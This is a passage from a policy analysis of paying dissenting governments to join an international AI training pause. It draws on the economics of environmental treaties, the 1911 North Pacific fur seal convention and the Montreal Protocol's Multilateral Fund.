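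Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this assumes away much of the problem. If some countries will cooperate however tempting it is to leave, it is hardly surprising that they can pay others to join. A treaty between sovereign states has to hold because each party prefers to stay, and Carraro and Siniscalco themselves recognised that commitment does not fit this. Finus adds that some environmental protocols already provide for transfers, but that governments are far behind with their payments. Supporters of a joint project might likewise promise money more readily than they pay it.

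Much of the early work assumed that countries were identical. Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) argues that payments do little among identical countries without commitment, but that strong differences between countries can substitute for commitment. In the five-member example, B could not pretend to be a dissenter if everybody could see that it gained 20 billion from the pause.

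Sælen (2016), in *Side-payments*, also reached an optimistic result by simulating climate clubs among very different countries. One or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of global emissions, provided the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. Clubs grew larger when new members helped pay for the next ones to join. Even so, the payments ranged from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

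Differences between countries help hold a coalition together only when the countries that gain most can afford to pay the rest. In 2026 the American government is the richest potential member of a joint project and one of the least convinced that a pause is necessary, so its partners would have to pay a country much larger than themselves. They could pay smaller dissenters more easily, but this might achieve little. Diamantoudi and colleagues (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that payments enlarged coalitions of dissimilar countries but added little to overall welfare.

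### Countries that wait for an offer

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, asked whether countries would still join an agreement if they expected payment for staying outside it. In their model, signatories reduce emissions at their own expense and can also pay outsiders just enough to make them reduce theirs. Staying outside also has a disadvantage, such as a loss of reputation or exclusion from trade agreements, which grows as more countries sign.

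In their example with 20 countries, 14 sign if there are no payments, but only 3 sign if signatories pay outsiders to cut emissions. Most countries would rather be outsiders, because signatories pay for their own cuts and share the cost of the outsiders' cuts. Total emissions are therefore higher with payments. In one version, countries would emit 20 units in total if they ignored the damage, and 8 would be best for them collectively. The 14 unpaid signatories reduce the total to 13.9, while 3 signatories paying 17 outsiders reduce it only to 17.7.

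This resembles what B and C did in the five-member pause, except that countries in Hoel and Schneider's model don't have to lie. They just choose the side that gets paid. Hoel and Schneider may understate the effect, because they assume that payments don't change the disadvantages of staying out. If paying outsiders made it more respectable to stay out, even fewer countries would sign.

However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the number of countries. With eight or fewer, all sign with or without payments. With nine, the number of founders in Forethought's design, eight sign without payments and seven with them. If this carries over to AI, the prospect of payment would do little harm in a small project but could do a great deal of harm in a pause that needed most of the world. The figures come from one set of assumed costs and benefits, and from a game that the countries play only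 once. Hoel and Schneider thought that repeated play would increase cooperation both with and without payments, but was unlikely to reverse their main results.

The governments in the example become eligible for payment just by not signing. A joint project could reduce this incentive to hold out by deciding who is eligible before anyone takes a position on the pause, based on facts that a government cannot quickly change, such as its national income or the number of AI chips it already has. But a pivotal government that didn't meet the criteria could still refuse to cooperate.

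### Better ways to divide the money

Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2006), in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*, were more hopeful about payments. They designed transfers that use the members' own gains and money from outside the coalition, and used a climate model to show that suitable transfers might bring almost all countries into a self-enforcing treaty. Outside money helps because it does not have to come out of the supporters' gains. When B and C were both lying, for example, A was 6 billion short, and an outside donor could have saved the pause by giving 6 billion. Countries outside the joint project that fear advanced AI might have a reason to contribute, although each would presumably prefer another country to do so.

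Transfer rules of this kind first give every member what it would get by leaving, then divide the surplus. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, showed that all the rules in their scheme make the same coalitions stable. In the five-member pause, members could divide the 40 billion surplus equally, by population or by need without giving anyone a reason to leave. They might still argue about which division was fair, which could delay the pause.

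If members don't know one another's outside options, the rules don't address the problem of false claims like B's. A rule that guarantees each member its outside option would pay B based on its false claim. Hoel and Schneider worry about governments positioning themselves to receive payment, whereas research on transfer rules mostly examines which payments would keep a coalition together once everyone's costs are known. Both can be right, but a project that can check its members' costs has more reason to trust the optimistic results.

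Some coalitions cost too much to hold together, even with perfect information. *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, 2013) found that no set of transfers could stabilise an agreement among all countries in its climate model. Transfers could stabilise some smaller coalitions that still reduced emissions considerably, but more ambitious targets made the coalition collapse. The strict AI pause that Scher and colleagues propose might collapse for the same reason.

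In Weikard and Dellink's simulation of an emissions agreement among 12 world regions, the regions sign once for a whole century. The best stable coalition consists of the United States, Eastern Europe, China, India and a group of fast-growing Asian economies, and it achieves 46 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. The United States pays the other members 663 billion dollars over the century, in present value. China receives 452 billion of this because it can cut emissions cheaply. Western Europe and Japan, which are outside the coalition, pay nothing, and each gains more from the agreement than the United States does. If some supporters of an AI pause paid the dissenters, other supporters might similarly benefit without paying.

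Economists also disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens after a member leaves. *Climate Coalitions* compares two definitions of stability in the same climate model. An agreement among all countries is stable, with the right transfers, under a definition that usually assumes the agreement collapses when a member leaves. It is unstable under the definition that Weikard and Dellink use, which assumes the remaining members carry on. Similarly, the five-member pause is stable if any exit ends it, but unstable if a member can leave and gain a head start worth 10 billion. To estimate the cost of payments, a joint project therefore first has to know whether the remaining members would really abandon the pause after one left.

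### The price at each renewal

The five-member example covers a single year. If the members renew the pause annually, they also renegotiate the payments, which are likely to rise because better algorithms and chips would make the model that D and E are giving up more valuable each year. Suppose D and E's losses grew by half annually while the supporters' gains stayed at 60 billion. The payments needed would be 20 billion in the first year, 30 billion in the second, 45 billion in the third and 67.5 billion in the fourth. By then the payments would exceed the supporters' gains, and the pause would fail even if everyone had told the truth.

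The supporters could cover the 7.5 billion shortfall in the fourth year by saving some of their earlier surpluses, which are 40 billion in the first year, 30 billion in the second and 15 billion in the third. They should not give the dissenters the savings in advance, however, because D and E could keep the money and leave anyway. The supporters' own gains could also rise after a worrying accident, or fall if a successful pause made the danger seem remote.

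Members that support the pause could also become more tempted to leave as it goes on. A government that resumed training after three years could apply three years of better methods at once, while its rivals were still preparing to restart. The five-member pause can survive a head start worth up to 8 billion to each member, because the pause is worth 40 billion to them together, an average of 8 billion each. If the head start were worth 3 billion in the first year and doubled annually, payments could hold the members for two years but not for a third. A pivotal member would have a further reason to raise its price because it could threaten to leave at every renewal, much as some European Union governments with a veto have objected repeatedly.

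Weikard and Dellink nevertheless find that a round of renegotiation can help. In their simulation, a region that stays out of the first agreement may face a second agreement that suits it badly, while regions that belong to both share the surplus from the second. With renegotiation after 20 years, all 12 regions join the first agreement, and the two agreements together achieve 59 per cent of the possible gain. Renegotiating after 30 years achieves slightly more, 62 per cent, although one region stays out of the first agreement. Renegotiating after 90 years achieves only 47 per cent, because the prospect of a bad second agreement is then too distant to deter many regions from staying out.

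The threat of later punishment works only while another agreement is still to come, so in the last period the coalition shrinks to five members. Regular renegotiation of an AI pause, like payment in instalments, would probably do little to keep a member that expected to stop needing its partners.

### Fixed terms and the right to leave

Finke recommends that an international limit on AI last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A five-year term would give members fewer chances to renegotiate payments than annual renewals would, provided they also fixed the payments for five years.

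But everyone would know when the agreement was due to end. Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing to train larger models, and that interested parties would know when to lobby governments about renewing. This preparation would give a member more to gain from leaving just before it negotiated. To prevent it, the project might have to restrict chip purchases and data centre construction as well as training, which would increase the dissenters' losses and the cost of compensating them.

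The renewal rule also determines which governments can block an extension. If an extension requires every party's agreement, any one of them can demand payment at the end of the fifth year. Finke suggests that the agreement of a designated group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. Members could adopt a similar rule for extensions, so that only governments in that group could demand payment by threatening to block one.

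A government could also hold out over the end of a pause. One condition Finke considers for relaxing the limits is the creation of a global AI project. If the agreement required a particular country to join that project, the country would have considerable influence over how long the limits lasted. It could ask its partners to pay it for letting them resume.

Finke would let a party withdraw during the term only because of extraordinary events, and with the four months' notice described earlier. Notice reduces the value of a head start, since the other members can prepare to resume while the departing member waits. It helps less if they have dismantled their largest data centres, because the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months and they might be unable to catch up in time. A government could also give notice without intending to leave, so that its partners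 had four months to offer it something.

A requirement to cite extraordinary events before withdrawing would probably not stop a determined government. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed a party to withdraw if such events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Having to give public reasons might at least embarrass a strategic holdout, which would have to declare its supreme interests in danger and then agree to stay for a modest payment.

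Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without an exit clause can generally leave only if all the others consent, with exceptions such as a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. A dissenter that respected this rule might have to pay the supporters to let it leave. Finke cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships. No party could end it for about 14 years, and ending it required two years' notice. Finke considers the treaty relatively successful, but several parties broke it in spirit or outright. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, as soon as its minimum term ran out.

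## Fur sealing, 1911: a share of the catch for those who stopped

Japan left the naval treaty as soon as it could, but it stayed for almost 30 years in an older treaty that paid it to stop hunting seals at sea. Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year in open water. In 1911 the main herds bred on the American Pribilof Islands, the Russian Commander Islands and Robben Island, which Japan then held. Each government could limit the killing on its own shores, but its authority ended three miles out, and Canadian and Japanese crews hunted beyond that.

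Hunting at sea, or pelagic sealing, was especially harmful to the herds. Chandler Anderson, the State Department's counsellor and a negotiator of the treaty, explained in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Protection of Fur Seals and Sea Otter* (1912) that females swam to and from the islands while most males stayed ashore, so crews waiting offshore killed mainly females. On land, sealers could pick out young males and leave the breeding females alone. The American herd fell from an estimated two million or more in 1870 to 132,279 in 1910, according to the Department of Commerce's *Fur-Seal Skin Sales* (1922). Hunting on land also contributed to the decline, as the first company to lease the Pribilof Islands took 1.84 million skins there.

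The United States had tried for years to stop the hunting. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal rejected its claim to control the whole Bering Sea and set rules that bound only American and Canadian crews. In 1896 a congressional committee backed a bill to kill every seal on the Pribilofs if negotiations failed, which would have left other countries little to hunt. The next year Congress banned Americans from sealing at sea and closed the American market to skins taken there. That year the United States, Japan and Russia also signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it could not take effect because Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign relations, rejected it. In 1912 Anderson estimated that crews were still killing 9,000 to 12,000 seals a year at sea, with Canadians taking 3,000 or 4,000 of these and the Japanese the rest.

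### What each government received

The United States, Britain, Japan and Russia signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* in Washington on 7 July 1911. They banned their citizens from hunting fur seals at sea north of the 30th parallel, though native peoples could still hunt from small canoes without firearms. In return, each government with a herd gave the others part of its yearly harvest on land.

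| Herd | Kept by owner | To Canada | To Japan | To Russia | To the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 15% | 15% | none | – |
| Russian | 70% | 15% | 15% | – | none |
| Japanese | 70% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

Canada and Japan received equal shares of the American and Russian harvests, although Japanese crews had been killing about twice as many seals at sea. The treaty gave the skins to governments and did not require them to compensate the crews.

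A share of the harvest was worth little at first because the herds were small. The Americans took only 4,565 seals on the Pribilofs in 1912, so a 15 per cent share was 685 skins. The United States therefore also promised Britain and Japan an advance of 200,000 dollars each, which it would recover by keeping skins of equal value from their later shares. At the average price of January 1913, after selling costs, 200,000 dollars was worth about 5,800 skins. The treaty took effect on 15 December 1911, but Congress had not yet voted the money, and neither country received it until September 1912.

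### Payment while the harvest stopped

The negotiators also had to decide what Britain and Japan would receive if there was no harvest to share. The United States kept the right to stop killing seals on its islands whenever it chose, so the other two countries needed some protection in case their income fell to nothing. A profit share in a joint AI project raises the same difficulty during a pause.

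The United States guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins in any year with a commercial harvest, even if this came to more than 15 per cent. If it stopped commercial killing, it would instead pay each of them 10,000 dollars a year. It could recover these payments later, with 4 per cent interest, by keeping some of their skins above the first 1,000. But if an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals on the American islands, the United States could stop the harvest and pay nothing.

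Anderson told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in January 1912 that Britain and Japan would probably be "a little disappointed" if the United States halted the harvest without first seeing how well the ban on sealing at sea worked. That August, Congress halted commercial killing for five years. The United States would have owed nothing if the herd had been small enough, but the last count was above that level, though only by about a third, so it had to pay. The Department of Commerce's accounts show how much cash Britain and Japan each received from the American herd.

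| Date | Payment | Amount to each country |
|---|---|---|
| September 1912 | Advance | $200,000 |
| December 1913 to January 1918 | Five yearly payments during the halt | $50,000 |
| March 1920 | Balance of later harvests, after the United States had recovered its advances | $135,947 |
| November 1920 to October 1921 | Shares of further sales | $111,330 |
| Total | | $497,277 |

The yearly payments were small. The guaranteed 1,000 skins had been worth 34,672 dollars to each country in 1912, so the halt cut their guaranteed income by 71 per cent. At the same price, a Canadian catch of 3,000 seals at sea would have brought about 104,000 dollars a year. Even counting the advance, spread over the five years of the halt, Britain received 50,000 dollars a year, less than half as much. The payments were better than this comparison suggests, because the 104,000 dollars does not subtract the cost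 of ships and crews and depends on hunters continuing to find seals.

American sealing did not stop completely either. The islanders still killed seals for food, and the government sold the skins. Five sales between December 1913 and October 1917 raised almost 399,000 dollars before expenses. Britain and Japan had no claim on this income, because the 10,000 dollars a year replaced their share. Likewise, a dissenter that accepted a fixed sum instead of a share of the profits could find its partners still making a good deal of money from the approved models.

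A joint AI project could usefully copy the terms of the yearly payments, which were loans that the United States could recover only from future skins. If the harvest had never resumed, Britain and Japan would have owed nothing. A project could advance a dissenter part of its future dividends for each month of a pause and recover the money after training resumed. The dissenter would then have less reason to press for an early end than if it received nothing until the next model came out. But the project would be taking a larger risk than the United States did. Seals multiply when people stop killing them, so the halt made the loans easier to recover, whereas an AI project's models would become outdated during a pause and its income might fall.

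The exemption for a herd below 100,000 seals is a worse precedent, because it would have ended the payments just when the herd was in most danger. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let the project stop compensating dissenters in an emergency, when losing them would do the most harm.

### Why the bargain was affordable

The herd recovered. By 1921 the Pribilofs had 581,453 seals, more than four times as many as in 1910, even though commercial killing had resumed in 1917. The ban at sea and the halt on land both helped, but the counts can't show how much each contributed.

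In 1917 the Americans took only 1,943 skins commercially, but the guarantee entitled Britain and Japan to 2,000 between them. The shares became valuable the next year, when the American harvest rose to almost 35,000. A 15 per cent share was about 5,200 skins, more than Canadian crews had been taking at sea and about as many as the lowest estimate of the Japanese catch. Neither country had to send out a ship to get them. By March 1920 the United States had recovered its advances and the interest.

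Several things made this an easier bargain than an AI pause would be. Ending the hunt at sea left more seals for everyone, so the owners could pay the hunters out of the increase. The hunters were also giving up a declining business, and Anderson thought their catches had fallen because there were fewer seals left to kill. A government that stops training AI models expects to give up something that grows more valuable every year. It also helped that the treaty involved only four countries. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, counts the treaty as a success, and argues that among a great many countries, cooperation lasts only if there is little to gain from it.

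### Shares or trade controls

Paying Canada and Japan to stop might have achieved little if other countries had taken their place. Hunting at sea would become more profitable as the herd recovered, and the treaty did not bind ships under other flags. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* therefore lists "deterred entry" among the reasons for the treaty's success, along with banning the hunt at sea, redistributing the catch, and enforcing participation and compliance.

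The four governments closed their ports to anyone hunting seals at sea, whatever flag the ship flew. Anderson expected this to keep outsiders away, because the four together controlled the coasts around the hunting grounds, and a ship could not stay out long enough without a port. They also refused to import fur-seal skins from these herds unless the government that owned the breeding grounds had marked and certified them. Nearly all skins went to London for dressing and dyeing before merchants sold them around the world, so an outsider who caught seals would have had trouble selling the fur.

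The United States, Japan and Russia agreed to patrol the waters around their herds. Any of the four treaty countries could seize another's ship, but had to hand it over to the ship's own country for trial. Under the American bill to enforce the treaty, the court would also presume that a ship carrying sealing equipment in these waters had been hunting illegally until its owner proved otherwise.

These controls probably did more than the shares to keep outsiders away, since the shares paid outsiders nothing. But the controls depended on Britain. In 1897 the United States banned imports of skins taken at sea, but the hunting continued for 14 years while the London market stayed open. The shares and the advance gave Britain a reason to close that market and the Canadian ports, although the decline of the Canadian catch must have made Britain easier to persuade.

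This fits Barrett's more general argument, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that payments alone sustain almost no extra cooperation and that enforcement is the harder problem. In the seal treaty, the payments helped to obtain the enforcement. For a joint AI project, this suggests paying most to a dissenter whose cooperation would also restrict outsiders, such as a country that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Such a country could demand a high payment because it would know how much its cooperation was worth.

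### Why Japan left

No party could leave before 15 December 1926, when the treaty had run for 15 years. After that, any party could end it with 12 months' notice. A party could also ask for a conference at any time to discuss extending or changing the treaty, and Japan did so in 1926. Its ambassador said the seals were eating so many fish that they were damaging the Japanese fishing industry.

The United States agreed that Japan was entitled to a conference but asked it to wait, because Washington did not recognise the Soviet government and would not sign a treaty with it. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Grew) of a Conversation* records that Grew also questioned Japan's complaint. He understood that the American herd never came near Japan and that the Russian herd had shrunk, so if Japan's own herd was causing the damage, Japan could kill more seals on land. When a Japanese diplomat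 asked whether the other three countries could sign a revised treaty without the United States, Grew replied that it would be better not to hold a conference for the time being.

Japan stayed for another 14 years, then gave notice on 23 October 1940. Grew (1940), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded its terms for a new agreement. Japan wanted the right to hunt at sea and a standard of 850,000 seals for the whole North Pacific. It also proposed that governments stop sharing the skins. Japan was prepared to give up its share to hunt, whereas a strategic holdout would have asked for a larger share.

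In a second telegram under the same title, in June 1941, Grew suggested other motives. Japan might be retaliating for the American decision to end a commercial treaty, or might expect large profits from hunting a long-protected herd. But he noted that for many years Japan had given the same reasons for wanting a revision. He also doubted that the profits would be large, because American import rules would probably keep the skins out of the United States. If he was right, the trade controls still made hunting less attractive, but they were no longer enough to keep Japan in the treaty. Officials in Nagasaki were already preparing to catch seals with nets.

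The treaty ended on 23 October 1941, according to the Marine Mammal Commission. Japan and the United States were at war within seven weeks, so the import rules never had a fair test against a former member.

In 1957 the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*. It again banned hunting at sea, except for research, and let each country keep the skins its researchers took. The research programme, reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, included studying how much the seals' feeding reduced commercial fish catches and how much the seals damaged fishing gear. Japan had been asking its partners to address these losses since 1926, and its share of the skins had never made up for them.

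## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The seal treaty worked with four governments, but protecting the ozone layer required nearly every country to take part. This layer of the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Developing countries could increase theirs for a time before taking on commitments, as Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens recount in *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The original protocol gave them ten years, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

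A similar grace period might suit an AI pause. Governments that were behind could keep training until their models matched the leader's approved models, so the pause would not keep them behind. But the leader would have to give up its lead, whereas rich countries lost nothing comparable when poorer ones bought more refrigerators.

India and China didn't think a delay was enough, and neither joined.

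### A budget that grew when India and China joined

In 1990 the two countries had well over a third of the world's people but used only a small part of its CFCs. Both made the chemicals and expected demand to rise as millions of households bought their first refrigerator, so a treaty without them could have worked for a decade and then failed.

Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and owned the patents on many substitutes, and so should pay for the change. China called for an international fund at a conference in London in March 1989. The American government resisted until a few weeks before the decisive meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in 1987. The final text states that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental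 problems.

The parties created the fund in London in June 1990. They budgeted 160 million dollars for 1991 to 1993, plus up to 80 million if more countries joined the protocol, which in practice meant 40 million each for China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The Multilateral Fund lists its first budget as 160 million dollars, while *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives 240 million. The conditional 80 million probably explains the difference.

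India also wanted its obligations to depend on the money arriving. The amended protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on funding and access to technology. If a developing country cannot comply because it received too little help, it can notify the other parties, and they cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. A dissenting government might ask for the same protection in an AI pause, but a few months of training during that delay could produce the model the pause was meant to prevent.

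China and India withheld consent until they were promised payment, as strategic holdouts would. But a strategic holdout would gain from the agreement even without payment, and it is doubtful that either country expected to. They would have to pay for new factories soon, while most of the harm from a thinner ozone layer was decades away. Skin cancer, a major worry in rich countries, is also much rarer among people with darker skin.

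India and China also asked mainly for the cost of complying, when they could have demanded a share of what their partners stood to gain, which might have been enormous. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring the country long-run benefits of more than 3 trillion dollars, at a cost of about 21 billion. An extra 80 million dollars was very little to pay for the participation of India and China. Their claim was mostly fair, but other governments listened because the two countries were so large.

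Mexico, Egypt and Kenya had already joined without any promise of a fund. The fund later paid them under the same rules as India and China, so they lost little by joining early. Hoel and Schneider identified the problem that countries stay out when only outsiders are paid. The ozone fund instead pays developing countries that have joined, so a government gains nothing by staying out once the terms are settled. It could still gain by staying out during the negotiations, as India and China did.

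### What counts as a cost

The fund pays the incremental cost of complying with the protocol. After restricting CFCs, the parties restricted two groups of chemicals that had replaced them. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 added them to the treaty.

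The parties adopted a list of costs that the fund may cover. A factory can claim for converting its equipment, buying patents and designs, training staff and, for a limited time, using more expensive materials. A chemical plant that closes early can claim for the loss of its remaining useful life. Governments can claim for collecting and recycling old refrigerants. The fund deducts any resulting savings.

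Suppose a refrigerator factory spends 600,000 dollars on new equipment, but would have spent 200,000 dollars replacing worn-out machines anyway. If the new coolant costs an extra 50,000 dollars in the first year, and the new machines save 30,000 dollars in electricity, the incremental cost is 420,000 dollars. A joint AI project could use this method for a cancelled data centre, which has contracts and invoices, but not for the income a model would have earned if it had been trained.

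The fund also has to stop firms from building factories just to be paid to convert them. It does not pay to convert any CFC-using capacity installed after 25 July 1995, and it set later cut-off dates for HCFCs and HFCs. The cut-off is one of the fund's most useful rules for an AI agreement, because a government would gain nothing by starting a training programme just to be paid to close it. The rule would be unfair to a government that started late but had sincerely planned to expand, and such a government might refuse to join.

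The fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory, so it does not subsidise multinational companies. TEAP deducts 15 per cent from its estimates for manufacturing to allow for this. A similar rule for AI would exclude an American company's data centre in a dissenting country, though the country could lose jobs and tax income if the data centre closed.

### From proposal to final instalment

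A developing country usually applies through one of four agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme or the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The agency helps write a plan and later carry it out. In 2025 the Malaysian government approved a $10.19 million grant agreement with the World Bank, according to The Sun's *Malaysia terima geran US$10.19 juta laksana Pelan Kigali* (2025). The money would help three local companies change refrigerants, and would also pay for maintenance work, training and enforcement.

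The fund's secretariat reviews each proposal and compares its cost per kilogram of chemical eliminated with a limit set for each industry. The fund does not seem to pay these limits as a standard price. TEAP estimated the remaining cost of ending HCFC use at 549 million dollars for 2027 to 2029 if it applied the limits in the guidelines to manufacturers, but at 428 million if it used average figures from past projects. Countries that expected the maximum would therefore have overestimated the cost by more than a quarter.

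An executive committee of seven developing countries and seven contributors then decides. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. With all 14 members present, this means at least ten votes, with four or more from each group. Neither group can therefore impose terms or award money on its own.

The protocol's members try hard not to vote. In July 2026, they agreed on the membership of another committee without holding what would have been the first vote in the protocol's history, according to Sollberger and colleagues. Reaching agreement without a vote would be harder in Forethought's AI project, where the United States would hold a majority of votes on ordinary questions. A separate payments committee with equal numbers of payers and recipients might reassure dissenters, if the United States let it decide.

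The executive committee meets twice a year. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that at a recent meeting it approved 43 UNIDO projects worth 14 million dollars in 22 countries. Early projects each covered a single factory, so one factory could convert away from a chemical while another used more of it. From the late 1990s the committee therefore made agreements covering a whole industry or country. Under these agreements, the government accepts a yearly limit on the use or production of a chemical and receives money in instalments.

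Before the committee releases an instalment, an independent auditor normally checks whether the country kept to its limit. If the country exceeded it, the committee can withhold the instalment until the country complies again, and can cut the grant by a stated amount for each excess tonne. For HCFC plans, the committee asks the agencies to hold back 10 per cent of the refrigerator maintenance money until the final year, so that the government has something to lose until the end.

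A country that accepts money for a complete phase-out cannot get more later. TEAP explains that such a country has no remaining use of the chemical eligible for funding, so later changes to its agreement might affect its targets but not its grant. This prevents the price from rising at every renewal. A factory that has moved to another refrigerant also has little reason to go back. A pause in AI training has no equivalent final stage, because a laboratory that has paused for a year still has its engineers and chips and could resume training.

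### Trade bans on countries outside

The parties used trade restrictions as well as money. Under the protocol, they had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and, after an amendment, stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from non-parties. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits.

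South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade bans. It did so in 1992. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the bans became stronger as membership grew, because countries outside had fewer partners left to trade with. Each new member therefore made staying out less tempting, which is the opposite of what happens in most models of climate agreements.

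India and China were harder to threaten because they had large home markets and could supply themselves with CFCs. They had known about the trade bans since 1987 but joined only after the London meeting promised money. The bans may still have hastened their decision, because China hoped to export refrigerators and India wanted to sell CFCs abroad. The order of events suggests that the bans, though probably enough for many smaller countries, were not enough on their own for the two that mattered most.

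The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of whether money persuades governments to join without trade bans in force, because its bans do not start until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica. Of the other 22, four are on the fund's list of contributors and 18 are developing countries that could receive grants. Most governments therefore joined when money was available and the bans were still years away. But they knew that the bans were coming, and the amendment gave them plenty of time to make cuts. India, Pakistan, Iran and seven Arab states obtained a deadline of 2032 for the 10 per cent cut that other developing countries must make by 2029.

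The parties have been slower to punish one another. They did not suspend a member's right to trade in a controlled chemical until 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in HCFCs. Sollberger and colleagues mention the case among several compliance problems at that year's meeting.

In an AI pause, payments should likewise go mainly to countries with their own chip industry, because they are the hardest to threaten. But countries that import their chips might object that they received only threats. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this complaint by using both payments and threats with all developing countries.

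### How much the money achieved

Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by 2025 contributors had pledged 5.14 billion dollars since 1991, of which the committee had approved 4.49 billion for spending and the fund had paid out 3.90 billion. It also reports that by June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, at an average of roughly 420,000 dollars each.

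The fund reports that it helped to end 510,094 tonnes of production and use, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. That is about $8,800 a tonne, or somewhat less if the money spent on HFCs is excluded. Countries that use little of these chemicals received about $350 million, and larger users received $3.7 billion. The fund thus spent most of its money where it could prevent the most damage, even though small countries have the same vote as large ones at meetings of the parties.

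These totals do not show how much would have happened without the fund. Some companies saved money by giving up CFCs. Electronics makers, for instance, learned to do without solvents they had previously bought, and aerosol makers switched to cheap hydrocarbons. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that many countries' early cuts were what self-interest would predict, with or without a treaty. But they studied the late 1980s, before the fund existed, when most of the cuts took place in rich countries. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether India would have closed its plants without payment.

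DeSombre and Kauffman (1996) called the fund a "partial success story" in a study of its first years. It had helped bring developing countries into the treaty, but projects were slow to start. Later researchers have had trouble separating its effect from that of the trade bans, because nearly every developing country both faced the bans and received money, leaving no good comparison group of unpaid countries.

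The speed of some phase-outs is probably the best evidence that the money mattered. China accepted 150 million dollars in 1999 to close its CFC plants by 2010, and it ended most production in July 2007, more than two years early. Firms have little reason to abandon a working plant before a deadline unless somebody covers the loss. But UNIDO reports that Brazilian companies now convert more production lines than the fund pays for. UNIDO takes this as a sign that grants encourage private investment, though it could also mean that some companies would have converted without a grant.

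### CFC-11 from eastern China

China's CFC phase-out also exposed the weakness of paying a government to stop an activity that its companies can secretly resume. The fund had agreed to pay China to stop making CFCs and, under a separate plan of about $54 million, to stop using CFC-11 in insulating foam. According to official records, China had done both by 2010.

In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but this leakage should have been falling. The scientists suspected new production in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper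 than the legal alternative, an HCFC that was becoming scarcer as China phased it out.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced the gas using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. It estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from much of the world, so the source of the rest remained uncertain.

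China inspected foam factories, seized illegal CFC-11, closed plants and prosecuted offenders. The parties adopted two decisions on the emissions, and the second also dealt with how to strengthen enforcement. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level by 2019. A companion study by Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

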